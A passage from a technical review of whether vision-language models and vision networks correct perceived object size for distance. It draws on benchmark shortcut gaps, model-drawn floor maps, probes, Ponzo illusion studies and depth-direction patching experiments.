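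Dan addressed this with a regression that controls for difficulty, including how close each statement is to the threshold, how much of each object is visible, and how the generator built the scene. On the medium level, the "fits" gaps shrank to 24 points for Opus 5.5, 56 for GPT-5.5 and 29 for Gemini, all clearly above zero. For "taller", GPT-5.5 and Gemini still had gaps of 11 points, while Opus 5.5 had a gap of 1. The regression can control only for the kinds of difficulty that Dan measured.

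A gap is also what we should expect from partial size constancy. Suppose that an observer judges height as h × D^c, where h is the silhouette's height, D the distance and c the constancy index. Object B is r times as tall as object A and q times as far away. If q is greater than r, B has the shorter silhouette, and the observer will correctly call B taller only if

c > 1 − ln r / ln q

If one object is 1.3 times as tall as another and 1.5 times as far away, an observer gets the comparison right only if c exceeds 0.35. At twice the distance, c has to exceed 0.62, so an observer with an index of 0.5 would get the first comparison right and the second wrong. Each misleading statement therefore tests whether a model's index is above a threshold, which varies between statements. This calculation ignores camera tilt, but for a level camera, an experimenter could use it to estimate an index from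 true-or-false answers. The shortcut gap averages over these thresholds and loses that information.

"Between" and "touching" have more specific problems. All 30 false "between" statements with a misleading cue involve an object 30 to 60 degrees off the line, close to the borderline cases that Dan discarded, compared with only 4 of the 30 with a correct cue. Misleading cues and borderline geometry coincide so closely that no regression can separate them. The models also use "between" more loosely than Dan's rule allows. When Dan gave them exact floor positions without stating the rule, gaps of 28, 23 and 10 points remained for Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

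In the true "touching" statements with a misleading cue, a third object hides the contact. Opus 5.5 recognised only 10% of these contacts, but the picture may not show enough to recognise them. It recognised 83% after Dan told it only that the test contained no near misses, which implies that any pair that looks close must be touching. Excluding the "between" and "touching" statements, the average gap on the three levels is 7 to 12 points for Opus 5.5, 27 to 29 for GPT-5.5 and 17 to 22 for Gemini.

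### What distance scaling alone would achieve

A simple program, which Dan calls the size-constancy reader, provides a benchmark for "fits". It scales each pixel width and each pixel gap by how far below the horizon it lies, which corrects for distance. It doesn't correct for slant. The table gives the percentage of misleading "fits" statements that the program and the models got right, as a range over the three levels:

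| | Object doesn't fit but looks narrow enough | Object fits but looks too wide |
|---|---|---|
| Size-constancy reader | 87–97 | 3–17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80–87 | 50–73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 47–50 | 10–27 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33–63 | 47–70 |

An object that looks deceptively narrow stands farther away than the gap, so the program can get the answer right just by scaling for distance. When an object looks deceptively wide, the gap is usually slanted, as it is for the pink cube, and the program almost always fails.

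Opus 5.5 comes close to the program on the first kind of statement. Its errors are mostly about slanted gaps, so its 32-point difference on "fits" is only weak evidence against size constancy. Together with its results for "taller", this suggests that its judgements largely follow object size in these scenes, although the results don't show whether it infers size from distance or from the horizon.

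GPT-5.5 and Gemini score well below the program on the first kind, so they have trouble with size constancy. But they don't rely only on image extent, because a model that only compared pixels would score 0 in both columns. Each percentage is based on 30 statements per level, so a score near 50% is uncertain by about 18 points.

More reasoning narrowed the "fits" gap on the medium level. With high effort and a budget of 16,384 tokens, the gap fell from 32 to 10 points for Opus 5.5, from 65 to 43 for GPT-5.5 and from 45 to 30 for Gemini. Accuracy on the misleading "fits" statements rose to 88%, 57% and 68%, so GPT-5.5 was below chance only at low effort. Each result comes from one run, and the interval for Gemini's change just includes zero. How strongly a model tends to follow the picture therefore depends partly on how long it reasons.

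### Supplying the missing measurements

To find out where the errors arise, Dan gave the models some of the intermediate results as text. The pixel measurements include each object's outline, its visible area and the point where it meets the floor. The camera depths are each object's distances from the camera. The ground coordinates give positions on the floor and true sizes. A program that reads the same text shows how many "fits" statements each input is sufficient to answer:

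| Input | Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini | Program's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 32 | 65 | 45 | – |
| Picture, pixel measurements | 15 | 68 | 42 | 65% |
| Pixel measurements, no picture | −3 | 42 | 18 | 65% |
| Picture, pixel measurements, camera depths | 10 | 17 | 20 | 97% |
| Ground coordinates, no picture | 0 | 0 | −2 | 100% |

The three middle columns give the shortcut gap for "fits" on the medium level. The gap disappears with ground coordinates, which shows that the models can interpret the question and do the comparison. When Dan also supplied exact definitions, they answered at least 99% of the statements correctly over all five relations.

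GPT-5.5 benefits from being given depths but not exact pixel widths. Evidently it can measure the silhouettes well enough but doesn't get usable distances from the picture, or doesn't apply them to the widths. Most of Opus 5.5's improvement comes from the pixel measurements. Gemini improved about as much when Dan removed the picture as when he added depths, so it may rely on the picture over the numbers. Supplying depth as a second, colour-coded image reduced the gap over all relations by only 4 to 8 points.

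Depths did not help with "taller". With pixel measurements and camera depths, the gap rose from 17 to 35 points for GPT-5.5 and from 17 to 28 for Gemini. A likely reason is that a silhouette seen from above includes part of the object's top, so multiplying its pixel height by its distance doesn't give the object's physical height. Dan's own program got only 69% of the "taller" statements right from these numbers. A model that applied the textbook formula for distance-scaled extent would also make errors.

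### Maps drawn by the models

In a separate task, the models saw only the picture and had to list every object's position on the floor, as if drawing a map from above. A camera that looks down at an angle compresses depth, so two objects a unit apart in depth have fewer pixels between them than two objects a unit apart side by side. Copying positions straight from a medium-level picture therefore gives a map with a typical depth-to-width ratio of 0.61, where 1 is undistorted. Opus 5.5's maps had a ratio of 0.83.

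Dan turns the ratios into a constancy index, which is 0 for a copy of the picture and 1 for the true layout:

ln(map's ratio / copy's ratio) / ln(1 / copy's ratio)

For Opus 5.5, this gives

ln(0.83 / 0.61) / ln(1 / 0.61) = 0.308 / 0.494 = 0.62

The published value is 0.60 because Dan calculated the index for each scene and took the median. GPT-5.5 scored −0.01 and Gemini 0.07. On the hard level, where the lower camera compresses depth to 0.30, the three models scored 0.63, 0.12 and 0.37. Dan estimates a human index of about 0.5 from older experiments on how people judge shapes on the ground, but collected no human answers for these pictures.

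Opus 5.5's index barely changes between levels, but Gemini's does because its maps combine two effects. Across both levels, Gemini's maps undo 58% of the squeeze on a logarithmic scale, which alone would raise the ratio from 0.61 to 0.61^0.42, or 0.81. But Gemini also shrinks every map's depth by a constant factor of 0.78, which lowers the ratio to 0.63. GPT-5.5's maps have almost the same ratio, 0.61, because they undo only 18% of the squeeze.

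A model whose map is a plain copy of the picture, with a map index of 0, could still have fairly good size constancy, because the map indices don't measure constancy for object size. Suppose such a model used its map's depths to scale sizes and placed the middle of the scene at the correct distance of 10 units. With a ratio of 0.61, objects at 8 and 12 units would be placed at 8.8 and 11.2. The ratio of their distances would be 1.28 instead of 1.5, which implies a constancy index for size of ln 1.28 / ln 1.5, or about 0.6.

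The maps may have little to do with the models' answers. On the misleading "fits" statements, the answers that follow from a model's map correlated only weakly with the answers it gave from the picture, at between −0.18 and 0.23. Dan used the true sizes when scoring the maps, so the published scores reflect only positions. The models also listed a diameter for each object, which would be better evidence about size. Regressing log diameter on log pixel width and log distance would give the constancy index for size directly.

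### Photographs, and probes of two open models

To see whether the same tendency appears in photographs, Dan used CV-Bench, an existing set of questions about real and synthetic images. Its 3D questions are about which of two objects is closer to the camera or to a third object. They test distance, so they can't confirm the results for "taller" and "fits".

When asked which of two objects was closer to the camera, the three models were right 95 to 98% of the time. They did 10 to 22 points worse on the 88 pictures in which the farther object was lower in the frame. When asked which was closer to a third object, they did 19 to 48 points worse on the 119 pictures in which the correct object wasn't the closer one in pixels. Dan did not adjust these differences for difficulty.

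The size of an object's box in the picture had no reliable effect on judgements of which object was closer. This agrees with the result for the rendered shapes, but it doesn't show that the models ignore image extent in photographs. A model that used familiar size would compare an object's extent with the usual extent of such objects, so it could correctly place a bus farther away than a cup even if the bus had the larger box.

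The companies that make the three models don't release the models' internal activity, so Dan trained linear probes on two small open models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The probes predicted each object's position on the floor, not its size. In the 4B model, a probe at layer 16 explained 93% of the variance in the objects' depth within a scene. Using exact pixel measurements instead, the same kind of probe explained 87%, and a more flexible method explained 95%. The model's activity therefore contains about as much depth information as the picture does, although the maps the model draws have a depth-to-width ratio of only 0.25.

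We can't conclude that the model computes distance. In these scenes, depth correlates with an object's row in the picture at −0.94, so much of the probe's success could come from a signal for vertical position. The probes also don't explain the larger models' errors. The 4B and 8B models had little or no positive "fits" gap (2 and −10 points) and answered only 53 to 56% of all statements correctly even with ground coordinates. Their "taller" gaps were 33 and 22 points, but we can't tell from a depth probe whether they contain a feature for physical height. Dan changed some of the models' answers about which object was closer by editing their depth signal, but did not try this with "taller" or "fits".

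### Size constancy scores in 155 models

A larger survey reveals less about whether each model follows image extent or inferred object size. In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 155 models on colour, shape and size constancy, mostly with photographs and videos. After they removed outliers, average accuracy was 58% for size, 59% for colour and 72% for shape. Larger models did better. The fitted line for size constancy rises by 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters (the adjustable values in a network), more than for colour or shape, but parameter count explains only 31% of the variance in size-constancy scores.

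Sun and colleagues suggest that size constancy improves steeply beyond about 10 to 13 billion parameters, and compare this to a phase transition. But the regression they report is linear in the logarithm of the parameter count, which by itself is not evidence of a threshold.

The greater difficulty is that a high score has several explanations. Sun and colleagues illustrate size constancy with a distant car that seems as large as a nearby one, but a model could give that answer just by knowing how large cars usually are. If the objects in a test always had the same physical size, a model could also succeed by always answering "the same". Sun and colleagues ask whether the models are truly insensitive to physical changes or have only learned correlations from their training data. CueClash rules out the first two explanations by using random sizes and balanced cues, so its results are stronger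 evidence about size, even though it covers far fewer models.

### When rescaling leaves the estimate unchanged

In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) asked twelve open vision-language models for the sizes of objects in centimetres. They photographed 70 cluttered everyday scenes and measured the objects in them with a tape, which gave 331 questions, such as how tall a microwave is. The models answered first from the full photographs and then from altered versions.

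In one test, the researchers cut out the object, put it on a plain grey background and scaled it by 1.4 or 0.6. If a model's estimate followed image extent, it would change by the same factor. Enlarging the object left the median estimate unchanged for all twelve models. Shrinking it left the median unchanged for eight models, and multiplied it by 0.95 for InternVL3.5-241B, 0.83 for LLaVA-OneVision and 0.80 for both Gemma3-4B and LLaVA-v1.6.

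Meivar and colleagues nevertheless classify LLaVA-v1.6 as invariant, because only 54% of its estimates fell and their criterion requires 55%. A factor of 0.80 means the estimate changes as extent to the power ln 0.80 / ln 0.6, or 0.44. So at least three of the twelve models depend partly on extent when the object is small. A median can also stay the same when many individual estimates change, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B's did when 42% of its estimates fell.

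It would be easy to take the unchanged estimates as size constancy. But the grey background left a model nothing to correct with except what it knew about the object. What an unchanged answer means also depends on the question. The next table gives the factor by which each answer should change when an experimenter shrinks a cut-out object to 0.6 of its extent:

| What the model assumes | Size estimate | Distance estimate |
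|---|---|---|
| The object has its usual size | 1 | 1.67 |
| The object is at a fixed distance | 0.6 | 1 |
| A compromise halfway between them | 0.77 | 1.29 |

If a model's size estimate stays the same when an object's image shrinks, the result is consistent with the model using the object's familiar size. If the distance estimate stays the same instead, the model is treating the smaller image as a smaller object, as the depth networks that van Dijk and de Croon tested with resized cars did. Reporting both results as "invariance to apparent size" would obscure the difference between these opposite strategies.

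Other results in *Ill-Posed by Design* also point to familiar size. ChatGPT 5.5, queried with text alone, came within 10% of the true dimension on 37% of the questions. The best open models reached 31% with the full photographs, and a person looking at the photographs reached 39%. Qwen3-VL-235B was about as accurate with the cut-out object (33%) as with the whole scene (31%), so the object's surroundings evidently didn't help. When Meivar and colleagues showed the model a different object from the same photograph, its accuracy fell to 11%.

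The image still helps, since the same model reached only 21% from the question alone. It may help the model recognise the kind of mug or chair, or reveal the object's proportions. Meivar and colleagues note that the estimates may instead have stayed the same because the image encoder brings objects to a standard scale before the language model receives them. Their results can't distinguish this explanation from reliance on familiar size. They also fine-tuned three of the models on measured objects, which raised accuracy by 2 to 12 points but didn't increase the models' use of image extent or perspective.

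Familiarity could explain the apparent conflict between CueClash, where some models follow the picture, and *Ill-Posed by Design*, where most ignore it. A model may rely on the usual size of a microwave when it sees one, and on the silhouette when it sees a cube that could be any size. Only one model, Qwen3-VL-235B, answered questions about pictures in both papers. Rescaling left its median estimate unchanged, and on the medium level of CueClash it had a shortcut gap of 24 points over all relations. But it is one of the five models that scored below 70% there even with exact positions, so its gap is poor evidence that it switches to silhouettes when shapes are unfamiliar. A direct test would ask the same model for the size and distance of both microwaves and random cubes, at several image extents. For a fixed camera, the size estimate divided by the distance estimate should change in proportion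 to the extent. If it doesn't, the model's two answers don't describe the same object, and an experimenter interpreting a size feature can't use either answer in place of the other.

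## Size illusions as a test of distance correction

In a size-illusion test, a model judges lines or discs that have no usual size, in a picture with little besides a cue to distance. The classic Ponzo figure has two converging lines, like railway tracks, with two horizontal target lines of equal length drawn across them. The upper target lies where the tracks are closer together, so it appears farther away. A system that corrects for distance should encode it as larger, and people do see it as longer.

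The corridor figure replaces the bare converging lines with a drawn or photographed hallway that has perspective and often texture. Yildiz, Sperandio and colleagues (2021) note in *A review on various explanations of Ponzo-like illusions* that this figure usually produces a stronger illusion than the lines alone.

The depicted distances follow from the drawing. Real tracks stay the same distance apart, so their separation g in the picture is inversely proportional to distance. If the tracks are 120 pixels apart at the lower target and 80 at the upper one, the upper target is 1.5 times as far away. For an observer with constancy index c,

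perceived upper length / perceived lower length = (g_lower / g_upper)^c

Full constancy would make the upper line look 50% longer. If it looks 20% longer, c is ln 1.2 / ln 1.5, or 0.45.

The test cannot distinguish distance-scaled extent from relative extent, because both predict the same illusion. A 100-pixel target spans 0.83 of the track's width at the lower position and 1.25 times its width at the upper one, and the ratio of those two numbers is also 1.5.

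### Misapplied constancy and its rivals

Richard Gregory proposed in 1963 that the illusion is misapplied size constancy. In his account, the visual system infers depth from perspective and texture and adjusts perceived size for it, as it would in a real scene, even though the page is flat.

Some of the evidence that Yildiz and colleagues review fits this account well. In a 1969 study by Leibowitz and colleagues, a picture of a railway produced an illusion of 32% in students in Pennsylvania and 18% in students in Guam, who had seen fewer long vistas and straight edges. But the two groups barely differed on the classic line drawing. Children born blind from dense cataracts saw Ponzo-like illusions within days of surgery, so the effect seems to need very little visual experience.

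The orientation of the targets also matters. Correction for distance should enlarge an object's apparent height as much as its apparent width, but Schiffman and Thompson found the classic illusion only with horizontal targets. However, Prinzmetal and Beck found that apparent height also increased in a corridor figure.

Several theories explain the classic figure without depth:

| Theory | Why the upper line looks longer | A result against it |
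|---|---|---|
| Contour proximity | Its ends are closer to the converging lines | The illusion survives when each eye sees only the targets or only the converging lines |
| Pool-and-store | One glance takes in its ends and the converging lines; the lower line needs eye movements, which make it look shorter | The illusion occurs in afterimages, which move with the eye |
| Assimilation | People overestimate the narrow widths between the converging lines, and the target's apparent length follows | The contrast between the targets and the converging lines affects the illusion |
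| Tilt constancy | The slanted lines distort the apparent direction of an imaginary line joining the targets' ends | Slanted lines that converge the other way abolish the illusion when they should reverse it |

Prinzmetal and Beck, who proposed the tilt theory, also found that tilting observers by 30 degrees strengthened the classic illusion but not the corridor illusion. They concluded that size constancy explains only the corridor illusion. Yildiz and colleagues still favour a revised constancy account for both, partly because it alone predicts that adding depth cues should matter. Their own experiments gave mixed support for this prediction. Adding perspective to a textured corridor strengthened the illusion, but adding texture to a corridor that already had perspective did not.

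Nearby contours are a particular concern in artificial networks because a unit that pools activity around the end of a target will respond differently if another line runs through the same patch, even without information about depth. A positive Ponzo result therefore shows that context changes the encoding of the target in the direction that distance correction predicts, but it does not show that distance causes the change.

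One useful control replaces the converging lines with a narrow box around the upper target and a wide box around the lower one, which keeps the gaps between the targets and the lines beside them but removes the slant. When Prinzmetal and colleagues tried a background of this kind, the results favoured tilt constancy over an explanation based on the gaps. If a model still showed the effect with the boxes, proximity or relative extent would be enough to explain it.

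A negative result is ambiguous too. The model may not correct for distance, or it may do so in photographs but not treat two bare lines as a receding surface. It may also have inferred, accurately, that both targets lie on a flat page, in which case a perfect distance correction would leave them equal in size.

### What a decoder's error would mean

*MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) provides image sets and code for testing networks on 30 psychological findings. Its Ponzo images show a red and a blue target line, one above the other. In the scrambled condition, the targets differ in length and the other line segments are scattered at random. In the illusory condition, the targets are equal in length and the other segments form a railway track. A third condition puts targets of different lengths on the track.

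The experimenter trains a small decoder (also called a probe) on one layer's activity to predict each target's length in pixels in the scrambled images, then tests it on the illusory ones. If the model shows an effect like the human one, the decoder should overestimate the upper line's length relative to the lower line's.

Suppose that both targets are 100 pixels long and that the track has the spacing given above. In the scrambled images, the loose segments don't indicate consistently that one target is farther away. A layer's signal for distance-scaled extent may therefore agree with its signal for image extent, and training could lead the readout to use either. The table gives the expected outputs, assuming that the scrambled images suggest a distance midway between those of the two targets on a logarithmic scale:

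| What the readout uses | Upper line | Lower line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image extent | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Distance-scaled extent | 122 | 82 | 1.5 |
| Both equally | 111 | 90 | 1.22 |

In general, if w is the weight on distance-scaled extent,

ln(upper output / lower output) = w × ln(g_lower / g_upper)

If pixel length and distance-scaled extent always agree in the training images, those images don't determine w, the weight the readout gives to distance-scaled extent. The readout's error could then be anywhere from 0 to 50%, even if the layer contained both signals perfectly. If the random segments change the inferred distance from image to image, distance-scaled extent predicts pixel length less well, and training pushes w towards 0. A null result is therefore weak evidence that the layer has no object-size feature. Training the readout on physical sizes in rendered scenes, then testing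 it on the figure, would be more likely to reveal such a feature.

Contour proximity would also produce a ratio above 1, but it doesn't predict a specific value. The experimenter could repeat the test with vertical targets, which the converging lines should affect much less if proximity is the cause.

The third condition helps check the readout. With w = 1, the readout should treat an upper line of 67 pixels as equal to a lower line of 100. If its output barely changes with the true lengths once the track appears, the readout has failed to transfer to the new images, and its error on equal lines can't be interpreted. Turning the track upside down would be another good check, since the overestimate should move to the lower line.

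Biscione and colleagues ran 9 of their 30 experiments, on 15 networks, and haven't reported a result for the Ponzo illusion. The Müller-Lyer arrowhead illusion was mostly absent, and results were mixed for the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which surrounding circles change the apparent size of a central one. Most networks overestimated the lower of two identical arcs, as people do in the Jastrow illusion, but some estimates were around ten times the true size. These results come from the layer of each network that showed the largest effect. Choosing that layer makes illusions easier to find, so the missing Müller-Lyer effect is more convincing.

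### Tests of recognition networks

An earlier study, *Exploring Perceptual Illusions in Deep Neural Networks* (Ward, 2019), did test the Ponzo figure. It compared people with VGG19, a network trained only to classify photographs. People saw an illusion and chose which of two test items matched the relevant part, such as a line. VGG19's "choice" was the item that produced activity in a late layer more similar to the activity produced by the whole illusion.

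VGG19 distinguished the two versions of the Müller-Lyer figure, with matches that were 37% too short for one and 5% too short for the other, while people's matches were 16% too short and 22% too long. For the Ponzo figure, people judged the upper line 24% longer than it was, but Ward could not fit a curve to the network's choices and so could not estimate its effect. A failed fit often means that the method doesn't suit the stimulus, and it shouldn't count as a measured effect of zero.

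The method was probably unsuitable because Ward could ask people to attend to one line, but the network comparison used the entire image, including the converging lines and the second target. Ward acknowledges that it is difficult to give a network the same task, though a readout trained on the target's length avoids much of this difficulty. Ward also suggests training a network to recognise objects in 3D or to navigate. A Ponzo effect in such a network would be some evidence that these goals produce distance correction.

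In the conference abstract *Do deep neural networks perceive contextual visual illusions?*, Jang and Sinha (2025) report preliminary results from two kinds of measurement in networks trained on the same large photograph collection. Responses at the target's location followed its image extent, regardless of context. When Jang and Sinha decoded size from patterns across many units, illusion-like effects appeared in deeper layers.

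The two results are compatible, because context could alter the pattern without altering the response at the target. But units in deep layers respond to large parts of the picture, so the decoder may have picked up the surrounding shapes directly. The study also covered the Ebbinghaus, Delboeuf and Müller-Lyer illusions, and the abstract doesn't report the Ponzo result separately. Surrounding circles can change apparent size without any obvious depicted distance, so an effect pooled over these figures is weak evidence about whether a model corrects for distance.

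### How a memorised answer imitates an illusion

Vision-language models can also get the expected answer from memory, because their training data include the famous figures along with explanations of them. A model that recognises a Ponzo figure may recall that the lines are equal or that the upper one looks longer, depending on the question. The first answer looks like accurate measurement and the second like a human illusion, but the model can give either without comparing the lines.

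The simplest way to check whether a model is repeating the textbook answer is to alter the figure. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on six illusions, including Ponzo, using both the original figures and versions altered to reverse the correct answer. Overall accuracy was at chance, which is what a model would score by always giving the textbook answer, because half the images were originals.

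Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, who are not the group behind the survey of 155 models, added controls without the context. Their test set, VI-Probe, includes 27 illusions, of which 11 concern size. Three of those are Ponzo variants, but they have no separate scores. The original targets are equal, and the altered ones differ by graded amounts. A model gets credit only if it correctly answers both whether the targets are the same and whether they are different. The table gives accuracy on the size illusions, as percentages:

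| Model | Equal, with context | Unequal, with context | Equal, no context | Unequal, no context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98 | 2 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5, told to ignore prior knowledge | 14 | 66 | 100 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72 | 30 | 97 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, told to ignore prior knowledge | 54 | 52 | 96 | 66 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26 | 72 | 91 | 78 |

Without special instructions, GPT-5 almost never recognised a difference when the familiar context was present. It recognised 60% of the differences without the context, so poor measurement can't be the whole reason. Distance correction doesn't explain the failure either, because an observer with a Ponzo illusion would see equal lines as unequal, as well as seeing some unequal pairs as equal, such as the 67-pixel and 100-pixel lines above. GPT-5's answers fit a memorised "they are equal" much better. Overlaid measuring marks should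 make comparison easier, but they lowered its score on the unequal targets from 2% to almost 0.

The effect of the changed instruction is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues describe it as a switch from memory to visual analysis in GPT-5. But accurate visual analysis should have kept accuracy on equal targets at 98%, and it fell to 14%. The instruction didn't simply make GPT-5 answer "different" more often, because it still got every equal pair right without the context. Perhaps the context produced something like an illusion once GPT-5 stopped giving the textbook answer. Or perhaps GPT-5 recognised the figure, took the instruction as a warning against the usual answer, and gave the opposite one. Asking which target is longer could help distinguish these explanations, but VI-Probe only includes questions about whether they are equal.

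Claude Haiku 4.5 had a similar pattern without the instruction. This also reveals a problem with VI-Probe's main summary number, the illusion multiplier:

R = |drop in accuracy with context| / |drop in accuracy without context|

The drop in accuracy is measured from equal to unequal targets, and Sun and colleagues interpret an R above 1 as a sign that memory overrides vision. On the size illusions, GPT-5's R is 96 / 40, or 2.4. Haiku 4.5's accuracy rises by 46 points with context and falls by 13 without it, so its R is about 3.6. This would suggest that Haiku 4.5 relies on memory even more than GPT-5, although its answers changed in the opposite direction. Keeping the signs of the accuracy changes would avoid this problem.

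### The instruction ladder

In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 which side looks larger in new drawings of 25 illusions, and reversed the context to see whether the answer changed with it. The same question was given with eight different introductions, ranging from a false statement about which line is longer, through a neutral question and the illusion's name, to a true statement that the lines are equal. Each model ran both with and without written reasoning ("thinking") before its answer.

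For illusions with two sides, the main measure is

D = answers naming the illusion side / all answers naming a side

A model that always answers "top" gets a D of 0.5, because reversing the context moves the illusion to the other side. The Ponzo results were:

| Setting | Neutral question | Told the lines are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, no thinking | 0.74 (few side answers) | 0.52 |
| Haiku 5.5, thinking | 0.88 (few side answers) | 0.75 |
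| Sonnet 5.5, no thinking | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking | 0.50 | 0.46 |

After the models learned the truth, only Haiku with thinking had an effect clearly driven by the context. Sonnet scored 0.50, as it would if it gave a memorised answer, "the top line looks longer", whichever way the tracks converged. But it scored 1.00 on the Müller-Lyer figure, so it can follow a reversed context. Across the four settings, the models answered "same" for essentially all equal lines without the Ponzo context and were right 99% of the time when one line was 10% longer, so they could evidently measure the lines well enough.

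Asking which line was *actually* longer, instead of which looked longer, reduced illusion answers to between 0.4% and 13% across the 25 figures. In a line drawing, actual length is image extent, so correct answers don't show whether a model also represents object size.

Even Haiku's 0.75 may come from memory. Reversing the figure rules out a fixed answer, but a model could remember that the line nearer the narrow end looks longer, then find the narrow end in each drawing. In a preliminary check, the illusion's name and typical answer appeared in summaries of the models' thinking before the models replied. Watanabe concludes that the data can't show whether the models' answers come from an illusion-like process or from learned descriptions of how people see such figures.

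The size of the effect would be harder for a model to imitate than the choice of side. An experimenter could measure it by varying the ratio of the upper line's length to the lower one's until the model's answers switch. With distance correction, the switch should occur at a ratio of (g_upper / g_lower)^c. For c = 0.45, that is 0.83 with the original tracks and 0.73 if the lower gap is twice the upper one. A model that only recited the rule would not be expected to change its switching point by those amounts. Repeating the measurement with vertical targets in an unfamiliar corridor would also make contour proximity a less likely explanation.

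## Whether a distance signal inside the model feeds its judgements

A size illusion changes the picture around the target, so any shift in a model's size signal may come from the added lines rather than the distance they suggest. An experimenter can rule this out by keeping the picture fixed and changing the distance signal inside the model. This is also the most direct test of distance-scaled extent, because if the model computes size from distance, changing the distance signal should change the size signal.

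### The distance-swap prediction

A model that works this way follows the pinhole relation, with the inferred distance d in place of the true one:

ln s = ln h + ln d − ln f

If the image is fixed, so are the extent h and the assumed focal length f. An edit that raises the log inferred distance, ln d, by δ must therefore raise the log inferred size, ln s, by δ. For example, doubling the inferred distance (δ = 0.69) doubles the inferred size.

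A feature's activation a has its own units, which the experimenter can calibrate with b1, the feature's slope on log extent in the earlier regression. The constancy index is then

Δa / (b1 × δ)

This version of the index can show why the invented feature with a b1 of 2.89 had an index of only 0.70 against true distance, which the regression left unexplained. If doubling the inferred distance raises the feature's activation by 2.0, the index is 1 and the model's distances are compressed. If the activation rises by only 1.4, the feature corrects for 70% of the distance.

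With two objects in the picture, the experimenter can swap their distance signals. Suppose that the 0.5 m object at 5 m and the 1 m object at 10 m stand on the same tiled floor, each spanning 100 pixels. The table gives the ratio of the 1 m object's size signal to the 0.5 m object's:

| What the size signal follows | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Image extent | 1 | 1 |
| Distance-scaled extent | 2 | 0.5 |
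| Relative extent | 2 | 2 |
| Familiar size | ratio of usual sizes | no change |

Relative extent stays the same because it comes from comparing the object with the tiles or the horizon, which the swap doesn't change. The swap therefore separates relative extent from distance-scaled extent, which the Ponzo figure can't do. Familiar size also stays the same because it depends on the object's category. The model may compute familiar size before distance, if it infers distance from an object's usual size. Editing the distance signal would then come too late to affect size, but editing the category signal could change both.

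The prediction holds only if the edit does not change the extent signal. A direction found by moving one object back and forth may encode changes in both extent and distance. Adding it would then increase the represented distance and reduce the represented extent by the same factor, so a feature that perfectly tracked object size would not change. The images used to find the direction must vary extent and distance independently.

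### Removing and patching a depth direction

Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, edited a depth direction in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained only to classify images. The network splits an image into 196 square patches, represents each patch as 768 numbers, and processes these through 12 layers that combine information across patches. Sanghavi trained a linear probe at each layer to predict each patch's average depth, using indoor photographs with measured depth.

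The probe's average depth error was 1.13 m before the first layer, 0.875 m at layers 5 and 8, and 0.99 m after the last layer. In an untrained copy of the network, the error stayed between about 1.1 and 1.2 m. Sanghavi attributes the little depth information in the untrained copy to image position, since nearer things usually appear lower in indoor photographs. Sanghavi also argues that depth emerges two or three layers after object outlines, which were easiest to read at layer 5. But the depth error was already the same at layer 5 as at layer 8, to the nearest millimetre.

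To remove the depth direction, Sanghavi took the probe's weight vector w, scaled it to length 1 to get ŵ, and subtracted each patch's component along it:

a′ = a − (a · ŵ)ŵ

Here a is the patch's activation vector. For comparison, Sanghavi removed ten random directions in the same way. The table gives the probe's error in metres:

| Layer | Nothing removed | Depth direction removed | Random direction removed |
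|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | 2.85 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 2.29 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 1.31 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.60 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.99 |

Over all layers, removing the depth direction raised the error by 49 to 165%. Sanghavi says random directions changed it by less than 1%, although at layer 0 the error rose by 9%.

These numbers are weaker evidence about the network than they appear. The probe's output is w · a + b, and after the removal w · a′ is 0 for every patch. If Sanghavi applied the same probe again, as the description implies, it gave the constant b for every patch of every picture. The error in the third column is then the error of always guessing b, and it differs between layers because b does. Sanghavi suggests that layer 6 is least affected because depth is spread over several directions there, but the result would be the same if layer 6's b happened to be a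 better guess.

The random directions are a weak control for the same reason. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with ŵ, so removing it would barely disturb any probe, including one that had learned nothing useful. Training a new probe after the removal would better test whether one direction holds the depth information. Sanghavi acknowledges that the experiment shows that the direction matters to the probe but doesn't show that the network uses depth to classify.

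The patching experiment goes further, because it measures effects in later layers. Sanghavi chose 20 pairs of photographs with very different depths and, at one layer, gave the first photograph the second one's component along the depth direction:

a′₁ = a₁ − (a₁ · ŵ)ŵ + (a₂ · ŵ)ŵ

The other 767 dimensions kept their values. The next table gives how far the depth probes at later layers moved towards the second photograph, where 1 means all the way:

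| Patched layer | One layer later | Two layers later | Four layers later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes depth at each layer rather than simply carrying it forward. That may be right, but the effect could also fade because each layer has its own probe. Every transformer layer adds its output to a running total, so the patched component survives unless a later layer cancels it. If the next probe's direction is 60 degrees from the patched one and its weights are equally large, that probe will pick up only half of the change even if the network hasn't altered it.

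Either way, a size experiment has to allow for the edit fading between layers, because the predicted size depends on the distance signal that reaches the size computation. If an edit doubles the inferred distance at layer 8 and 40% of the change in log distance remains at layer 10, a size feature computed at layer 10 should increase by a factor of 2^0.4, or about 1.32.

### Depth that a model encodes but does not follow

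ViT-B/16 never has to judge depth, so its probe results can't be compared with depth judgements. Zou and Marttinen (2026) made that comparison for vision-language models in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*. They asked eleven models which of two objects was closer to the camera, in scenes where image extent or vertical position suggested the wrong one.

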